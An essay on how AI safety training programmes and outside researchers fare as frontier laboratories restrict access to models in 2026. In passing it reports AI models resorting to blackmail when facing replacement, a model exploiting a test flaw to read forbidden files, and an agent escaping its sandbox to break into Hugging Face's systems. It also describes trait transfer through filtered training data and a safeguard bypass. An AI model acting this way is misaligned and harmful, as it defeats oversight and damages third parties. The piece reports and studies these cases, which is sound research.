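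ARENA asked the 26 people who finished its May–June 2026 course how long it would have taken them to learn the four weeks of taught material alone. Their average answer was 9.6 weeks. One participant thought speed mattered less than having the structure and motivation to do it at all, and another doubted they would have learned even a tenth of it by themselves. These are guesses by people who had just enjoyed the course, but they suggest that attending a course helps a lot even when the material is free.

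ARENA gives out those places after a written application, a coding test and an interview. Its two main criteria are technical aptitude and how likely someone is to work on AI safety instead of general AI development, although the skills it teaches are useful for both. In 2012, Muehlhauser wanted committed people because they would be less likely to leak secrets. ARENA teaches only public material, so it doesn't have that reason to choose students by their motives, but its donors do have a purpose. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* records a grant of £817,200 in 2025 to prepare people for technical work on alignment.

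### Mentors from inside, students from outside

MATS, a fellowship based in Berkeley and London, takes people from exercises to research. Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a project with a mentor, who may work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers each fellow $19,200 for living expenses, $24,000 for computing, and free housing. It also pays for travel and, where needed, an American visa.

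The mentors usually give at least an hour a week. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, one large group of projects begins with a session run by Anthropic, where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects they would like to supervise. Fellows try some out for about a week before stating their preferences. Someone studying alone can read the same papers but doesn't hear which questions experienced researchers currently think are worth months of work.

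MATS mentions no general duty of secrecy, and fellows present their research at a symposium. Fellows in the group that Anthropic helps run usually write a paper as first or joint first author. Fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, and about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts got it. In August 2026, MATS added a residency of up to two years for longer projects.

AI Safety Camp was designed to need less of the mentors' time. In 2018, its founders planned for teams of three to five newcomers to work online for some months and then in person for two weeks. An expert would spend a few hours helping each team choose its question and later comment on its draft. This makes it easier to admit more people, but a team can go wrong for longer before anyone experienced notices.

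### Two ways for a laboratory to teach newcomers

Anthropic and OpenAI both train outsiders. Anthropic mostly gives its fellows work that it is willing to publish, while OpenAI hires its residents and lets them work on research it keeps private.

Anthropic Fellows spend four months on a research question, usually one that an Anthropic researcher has proposed. They don't need a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning. According to Anthropic, they mainly use open models and publicly available commercial models, and aim to produce public work, such as a paper. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* lists the pay as $3,850 a week in the United States, plus about $15,000 a month for computing.

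The programme began as a pilot for 10 to 15 fellows. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from their fellowship, according to Anthropic. In one earlier cohort, over 80% produced papers. The overall figure may be lower partly because recent fellows haven't had time to publish.

OpenAI launched its six-month residency in 2022 to replace two earlier programmes, and moved the emphasis from "curriculum-based learning" to helping with active projects. Residents are full employees on an annual salary of $210,000. They don't need a degree, but have to pass mathematics and coding tests that OpenAI considers as demanding as those for permanent staff. They begin with a starter project and work closely with a mentor for the first two or three months, then take on a task the team needs done.

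In an information session that OpenAI (2025) put online, the programme's manager, Jackie Hehir, called much of the research "extraordinarily confidential". Even applicants who have signed a nondisclosure agreement learn little about the team they might join. Hart Andrin, a former resident who had worked at hedge funds, said he couldn't have chosen between teams beforehand because he didn't know what any of them did. When Hehir asked him about the work, he used a published paper he hadn't worked on as an example of what a resident might do.

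OpenAI has trained professional poker players, physicists and neuroscientists through its residency. It hires strangers who do well on its tests, binds them to secrecy and then teaches them. This is direct evidence that a closed project can train people it doesn't already trust. But Lazarus (2025), in *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up*, put the number of residents at around 30 a year, about as many as ARENA teaches in a single course.

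### What the outcome figures show

The programmes' own figures make them look both very selective and very successful. Those for MATS applicants come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

| Programme | Applicants | Places | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 571 | 27 | 6 of the 26 who finished had full-time jobs in AI safety |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,210 | About 120 | 75% of all fellows from before 2026 now work in the field |
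| Anthropic Fellows, since early 2025 | Not given | Over 200 | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic |
| OpenAI residency, each year | Not given | About 30 | Nearly all who perform well get a job offer, according to Lazarus |

(ARENA gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another. Eight people who had been selected couldn't come.)

None of these programmes compares its students with similar people who didn't attend, so counting how many have jobs can overstate a programme's effect. At ARENA, all six people with jobs had received their offers before the course began, so the course can't have got them those jobs. Another six were being considered for jobs when it ended, and two of them owed this to being at ARENA or in the building it shares with other AI safety groups. Another eight were applying for jobs, so the course may yet help more people.

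The same problem affects MATS's 75%. MATS accepts about one applicant in 18, and people that good might well have found another way into the field. If 60% of them (an invented figure) would have entered it anyway, MATS would be responsible for only 15 of the 75 percentage points.

In summer 2026, MATS scored applicants for its main track, empirical research, and let about the top 600 apply to particular mentors. It could measure its effect by following those who narrowly made the cut and those who narrowly missed it, much as Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers whose papers were accepted with those whose papers were rejected. Some of those who missed it will have joined other programmes, so the comparison would show what MATS adds to the alternatives, which would help applicants decide how to spend the next three months.

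### What outsiders still can't practise

The most obvious gap is in large training runs. At $5 an hour for each GPU, a run like Hugging Face's for SmolLM3, which used 384 GPUs for four weeks, would cost about $1.3 million, although the same run would need fewer of the newer chips on Stanford's list. A MATS fellow's $24,000 budget would run 384 GPUs for about 12 hours. An Anthropic fellow's budget for all four months, about $60,000, would run them for 31 hours. Both budgets are generous for experiments on existing models, but neither would cover a large run long enough for a fellow to see the faults that appear in its second week.

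Practice on small models can also teach the wrong lesson. Summify reports that a Transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each word or word fragment separately, take about 44% of the computing in a small model but 80% in one with 175 billion weights. Suppose a student finds one trick that halves the computing in these layers and another that halves the rest. The second trick would save more in the small model (28% against 22%), but the first would save four times as much as the second in the large one (40% against 10%).

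| | Saving in the small model | Saving in the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the cost of the feed-forward layers | 22% | 40% |
| Halve the cost of everything else | 28% | 10% |

The student would prefer the second trick, while the company training the large model would want the first. A student who knows the percentages can correct for this. But some abilities seem to appear only in models above a certain size, and calculations on a small model can't show how a design affects them. According to the notes *CS336 Lecture 1*, the mechanics and the mindset are most of what carries over from small models.

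Unpublished methods are harder for outsiders to learn, since mentors from closed laboratories can't discuss them. OpenAI's residents learn such methods but must keep them secret, so they can't teach them to the next group of outsiders. Public courses also have trouble keeping up with published research. ARENA finds that AI safety techniques can go out of date within months, and it added several new topics for 2026.

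OpenAI runs a separate safety fellowship for external researchers, who get credits to use its models but no access to its internal systems, so they can study a model's dangers only after OpenAI has made it available to outsiders. If employees are right that some models are too unsafe to release, the researchers training to deal with such problems are practising on older and possibly safer models.

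### Why alignment research is easier to teach

Alignment researchers can do a lot of useful work without knowing how a company trained its model. Anthropic's fellows put 16 leading models from several companies in charge of email accounts at fictional firms, and found that models facing replacement sometimes resorted to blackmail. An experiment like this requires access to the models and ingenuity in designing the scenario, but not the companies' training code.

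In another project, fellows had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Bad behaviour could spread in the same way, even after the fellows had rigorously filtered the data. The effect appeared only when both models had started from the same base model. Anyone who can retrain an open model can repeat the experiment and learn from it. To judge whether the effect matters for a particular commercial model, though, they would need to know which models produced its training data, and the company may not disclose that.

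Someone who wants to make models more capable is in a worse position. CS336 teaches the published methods, but the improvements that would get a graduate noticed are the ones companies have most reason to hide. The programmes with mentors and funding also lean heavily towards safety, because donors who worry about AI pay for many of them. ARENA's entry rules would disadvantage a talented applicant who only wanted to build better models. OpenAI's residency, which is a job, is one of the few structured ways into the field for such a person.

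Early in 2026, Anthropic described its fellowship as a way to accelerate AI safety research. By September, the programme also had places for people working on reinforcement learning and on the speed of machine learning systems, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*. Constellation, an outside organisation in Berkeley, provides workspace and support for the safety and security fellows, while Anthropic supports the capabilities fellows directly. Anthropic plans to separate the applications for the two groups. Its publication figure covers all fellows together, so we can't tell from it whether capabilities fellows publish as often as the others. If they publish much less, that would be good evidence that a project's subject affects openness more than the type of programme does.

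### Wider entry or a supply of recruits

These programmes have removed some formal barriers. None of the three fellowships and residencies with the most places requires a doctorate, and MATS and OpenAI both help foreigners with visas. But critics could argue that donors are paying to train staff for the companies whose work worries those donors. ARENA says some of its alumni have become MATS fellows, and people from MATS's large group of projects often go on to Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. In past cohorts, between a quarter and half of Anthropic's fellows got a job offer from the company.

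The criticism doesn't fit Anthropic's programme, though, because the company funds it. ARENA, which does depend on donors, says its alumni also work at the evaluators Apollo Research and METR and at the British government's AI Security Institute. These organisations study and test models instead of competing to build the strongest, and they need people with the same skills. So donors' money does help train some independent experts, although nobody has published a count of how many stay independent.

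The entrants may also not be very new to the field. ARENA says it isn't a true entry-level programme. Of the 26 people who finished in June 2026, 12 had or were working towards doctorates and eight already had experience in AI safety. It advertises mainly through AI safety channels and a careers site, so people who have never heard of the field are unlikely to apply. OpenAI's residency is open to the self-taught, but *Residency 2026* suggests they prove their ability through olympiads and hackathons, the kind of evidence Muehlhauser favoured in 2012.

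MATS's scoring system shows how a programme can welcome every background and still favour familiar ones. For empirical research, the score in summer 2026 was

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS first multiplied the research mark by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the chosen projects, by 0.85 if it came from a neighbouring area, and by 0.60 if it was distant. The adjusted mark then counted for half the total score. On a ten-point scale, a biologist with a perfect 10 for research in a distant field would earn 0.50 × 0.60 × 10 = 3 points, the same as an AI researcher with a 6 for directly relevant work. Machine learning engineering made up half of the technical execution mark and mathematics only a fifth, so mathematics counted for 7% of the total. This scoring makes sense if the aim is to finish a good paper in 12 weeks, but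 it is less suitable for finding people who would be excellent after a year.

Language models did the first screening and graded the applications against these criteria. Applicants may not use language models to write any part of their application unless a test expressly allows it.

Those who do get in gain connections and credentials as well as skills. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, 24 cited professional connections and 21 cited a reference from their mentor. Only 123 people replied, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to do so. Still, the answers are consistent with a field in which employers can't read much of applicants' past work and rely on people they know. MATS can introduce newcomers to people in the field within three months, but it takes only about 120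 participants at a time.

Part-time courses can reach people who can't leave a job or family for a full-time one. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes an Australian course that taught only the core of ARENA's material on Saturdays, because the full curriculum would have taken 25 weeks. The organisers accepted 21 of 46 applicants, compared with about one in 20 at ARENA. They chose from written applications, without interviews, and asked each participant for a returnable bond of 150 Australian dollars to discourage dropping out. The organisers didn't need a laboratory's permission to run the course, because the material was already public.

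## What happened when outside researchers lost access to leading models

Most researchers outside the leading companies study AI models that they access as customers. A company can therefore disrupt their work by changing what a model will do for them, even if it publishes as much as before. In 2026, Anthropic and the US government each restricted the use of leading models, and in each case critics predicted more harm than anyone has documented so far.

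### Hidden limits and a quick reversal

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners. Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights, went to the public with extra safeguards. Most of these were classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request. If a classifier detected a request about hacking or biology, for example, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

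Anthropic treated requests for help with developing frontier language models differently. Fable would still answer them, but less well, and Anthropic wouldn't tell the user. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by altering the request, adjusting the model's internal signals or retraining a small part of the model. According to Fortune (2026), the rule was in one paragraph of a 319-page system card, the document in which a company describes a model and its tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quoted Anthropic's original estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

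If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and these organisations used Fable as much as the average customer, the limits would have affected 30% of their requests (0.03 / 0.1 = 0.3). They were probably heavier users than average, which would make the share smaller, but it could still have been a large part of one team's work.

The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) still includes the company's reason. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, although it wasn't sure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models, but it also wanted technical limits because the developers most willing to break the terms would otherwise benefit most.

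Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and works in the non-profit sector, objected in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published on the day of the release. He accepted Anthropic's right to restrict its model and thought the visible filters for hacking and biology were at least consistent. His main complaint was about the hidden ones. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned", and said he could no longer trust the best model in the world in his own field. He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier for AI research too, and suspected that it mostly wanted to protect its lead. He also thought the few people affected were important to safety because they spread AI, and an understanding of it, beyond a handful of companies.

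Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the non-profit research group Fast.ai, argued instead that a laboratory that wants to slow down self-improving AI should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it (Fortune (2026)).

Anthropic's argument only works if its safeguards are better than other developers'. But the limits depended on the subject of a request, not on how careful the requester was, so a cautious academic got the same treatment as a reckless company. Anthropic can't easily check a stranger's safeguards, so this doesn't prove that its motive was commercial. A company could easily have written the same rule whether it wanted to slow down careless rivals or all rivals.

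Anthropic backed down late the next evening, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. It apologised and told Wired that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. From that week, Opus 4.8 would answer the flagged requests, and users would see when this happened. Anthropic rewrote the system card on 11 June and recorded the change at the front. Lambert praised the speed of the correction but thought it did not fully restore trust. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

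The hidden limits lasted a few days at most, and nobody seems to have shown that they received a weakened answer, which would have been very hard to prove. Jonathon Ready, who trains some of the AI models in his small travel app, wrote in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) that if Claude gave him bad advice, he couldn't tell whether it was confused, his problem had no solution, or a hidden rule applied. He also feared that the rule would affect more ordinary companies as they began to train their own models. The loss of trust is well documented, unlike damage to particular projects.

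### What applies to Fable 5.2

On 27 November 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* described the hidden limits as if they were still in force. It relied on the 9 June system card, apparently in its original version. The current rules are in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that covers Fable 5.2 and the two earlier versions. Users see a notice when the model switches and a label on the answer with the name of the model that wrote it.

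| Subject of the request | What happens on Fable 5.2 | Way to apply for fuller access |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking computer systems | Opus 4.8 answers | Cyber Verification Program |
| Much of the biology that could help or harm, such as virology and drug design | Opus 5 answers | Life Sciences Verification Program |
| A narrow set of tasks in frontier model development | Opus 5 answers | None listed |
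| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | No model answers | None listed |

The restricted tasks in model development include building systems that spread training over many chips, designing AI chips, and writing low-level code for certain unusual chips. Anthropic charges customers for requests that this classifier blocks, even if Fable has not yet written anything, to discourage organised attacks on its safeguards. Anthropic says false alarms are rarer in this category than in most. The classifiers also check attached files and search results, so a user can trigger one without typing anything about a restricted subject.

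Stanford's public course on language models teaches students to run training on several GPUs, which is close to one of the restricted subjects. Nobody seems to have tested whether coursework triggers the classifier. If it does, the student still gets help from Opus 5 and knows why the model changed. A hidden limit would be much worse, because it could lead a beginner to trust a bad answer that an experienced engineer would be more likely to catch.

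The effects on biologists are easier to document. The day after the launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" and the question alone triggered a switch to the weaker model. A day later, the same question got a normal answer. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August, Anthropic cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85%. Even then, Anthropic wrote that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

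### The government order of June 2026

A few days after the launch, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic said the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including its own employees (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*). Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone.

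The order followed the discovery of a way past Fable's safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that both models were back by 1 July. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both very strong, according to Anthropic. The company admitted that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it later reduced these false alarms.

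Customers were without the models for at least two weeks. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, thought the government had meant all along to stop Americans from using the models too, and had used export controls because they were the legal tool it had.

Dozens of cybersecurity experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. They warned that it could slow the people who find and fix software flaws before hackers use them. There was good evidence that such models help with this work. Mozilla said its Firefox team had used an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to find 271 flaws, which it fixed in a single release. But no flaw is known to have gone unfixed because of the June order. Stokel-Walker also said foreign companies might turn to weaker tools or to Chinese models. Two weeks was probably too short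 for many of them to switch, so the episode is a poor test of what a lasting ban would do.

If Anthropic had kept the models running for Americans, the order could have divided researchers by nationality. It would have required Anthropic to bar its foreign researchers from a model that some of them had probably helped build. A clearance rule like the one Aschenbrenner proposed would at least give laboratories time to prepare.

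### Applying for Mythos

Anthropic has gradually let more people use Mythos. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Mythos 5 went first to the same programme, in collaboration with the US government (Anthropic). By September, life scientists could apply for version 5.1, and its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) promised a similar route for cybersecurity. Since November, organisations in either field have been able to apply for version 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

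Applicants have to explain who they are and what they want the model for. For most other work, they have little reason to apply, because Fable is the same model and performs about as well when its classifiers don't trigger. When the classifiers did trigger, Opus 4.8 took over, and the June version scored about the same as Opus 4.8.

One of Anthropic's tests gives some idea of what people gain from Mythos. Six biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that without AI tools the plans would have taken 72.5 working days on average.

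This suggests that a strong model can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge, but the evidence is thin. If being a specialist made no difference, non-specialists would still take the top two of six places by chance one time in five (3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5). Every team also had Mythos, so the specialists might not have won without it either. But if the result holds up, access to the best models will matter most to newcomers, who have the least specialist knowledge. Newcomers are also less likely to belong to an organisation that can pass the vetting.

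### What outside evaluators may publish

Companies also let some outsiders examine their models more closely than customers can. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Its findings were consistent with Anthropic's judgement that the models were far from replacing its researchers. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) links to an assessment METR published in November of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Another outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't meant to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and disclosed it.

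In these cases the public learned what the evaluators had found. The October 2026 dispute over evaluators' reports was about whether the public would continue to learn such findings as companies brought more evaluators inside. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a company shouldn't edit an evaluator's main conclusions before publication, and OpenAI took a similar position days later. Yet two people who knew about the talks told Reuters that until at least 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published (Stan).

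The companies worried most about evaluators who work inside a laboratory, because these evaluators might take its secrets to a rival. Possible precautions included having staff watch them and forbidding them to work at two laboratories at once. The concern is reasonable, since an embedded evaluator may learn almost as much as an employee. But evaluators who can work for only one company cannot compare companies, which is one of the most useful things an outsider can do.

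Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

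Reuters documented a negotiation but reported no case of a company suppressing a finding. Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators still puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because a new group needs permission from the company it is criticising to publish an unwelcome result, while an established group does not. A new group may also want more work from that company, which could make it cautious even if the company never asks for a change.

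### Models that only insiders use

Outsiders know least about the models that companies keep for themselves. Customers cannot test the models that people at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills might be too unsafe to release. Hammersley (2026) argued in *Frontier models, transparency and trust* that unreleased models give company researchers a large advantage over everyone else. His main example was Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who announced that he had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra.

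However, Alpöge said he had found the counterexample with Fable 5, which customers could also use. He may have had better tools or more computing power, but his result isn't good evidence that unreleased models were decisive.

Sometimes outsiders learn about internal work by accident. In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was evaluating internally escaped from its test environment and spent about two and a half days breaking into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline that independent researchers could study. If the agent had done the same on OpenAI's own computers, independent researchers would have had to rely on OpenAI to tell them about it.

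### Can independent safety research still be useful?

In 2023, after MIRI had stopped publishing most of its results and OpenAI had begun to withhold details of its models, people in AI safety asked whether independent researchers would soon know too little to be useful. The events of 2026 suggest that this depends on what those researchers study.

Researchers who study how released models behave can still do valuable work, like the Anthropic fellows' blackmail experiment. This research depends on knowing which model gave an answer, so hidden limits could have undermined it. Suppose a researcher gives Fable 100 tasks in building a training system, to see how close AI is to automating AI research. If the limits are hidden, the researcher would underestimate Fable without knowing it. If the switch to Opus is visible, the researcher can report that Opus answered, say, 40 of the tasks, but still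 can't measure how well Fable would have done on them.

That is a serious gap, because AI that automates AI research is one of safety researchers' main worries. METR could investigate it by invitation. Researchers without an invitation can study the question with open models, but the answer matters most for the most capable models.

Independent researchers are at a bigger disadvantage if they want to know why a model behaves as it does. Anthropic's staff examined the internals of Mythos 5 and found signs that it represented some of its reckless actions as wrong while carrying them out. To check this, an outsider would need the model's weights or other access to its internals, which customers don't get. Anthropic also blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning, partly to stop competitors from training on it. Outsiders can develop methods for this kind of research on open models, but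 they need Anthropic's help to check its conclusions about Mythos 5.

Access can also disappear in the middle of a project. Anyone studying Fable when Anthropic switched it off in June had to wait until about July to continue or repeat an experiment. Researchers who download an open model don't have this problem, because nobody can remove the copy on their own computer.

Independent critics got Anthropic to change the hidden limits in less than two days, using only a paragraph that Anthropic had chosen to publish. Without that paragraph, the critics might have discovered the limits much later or never. So the claim that private research makes independent safety work ineffective is too strong, but independent researchers are most effective when companies disclose something for them to examine.

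One suggestion in 2023 was that laboratories let some independent researchers see their private work under confidentiality agreements, without employing or directing them. Critics could reply that academics need to publish and that every extra person might leak. Embedded evaluators are now the closest thing to such a scheme, and their disputes with the companies are also about publishing and leaks. Their job is narrower because they check models for a company instead of pursuing their own questions. In September, Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. A newcomer who wants to see a frontier model from the inside without joining the company that built it may therefore need a job at a firm like Faculty.
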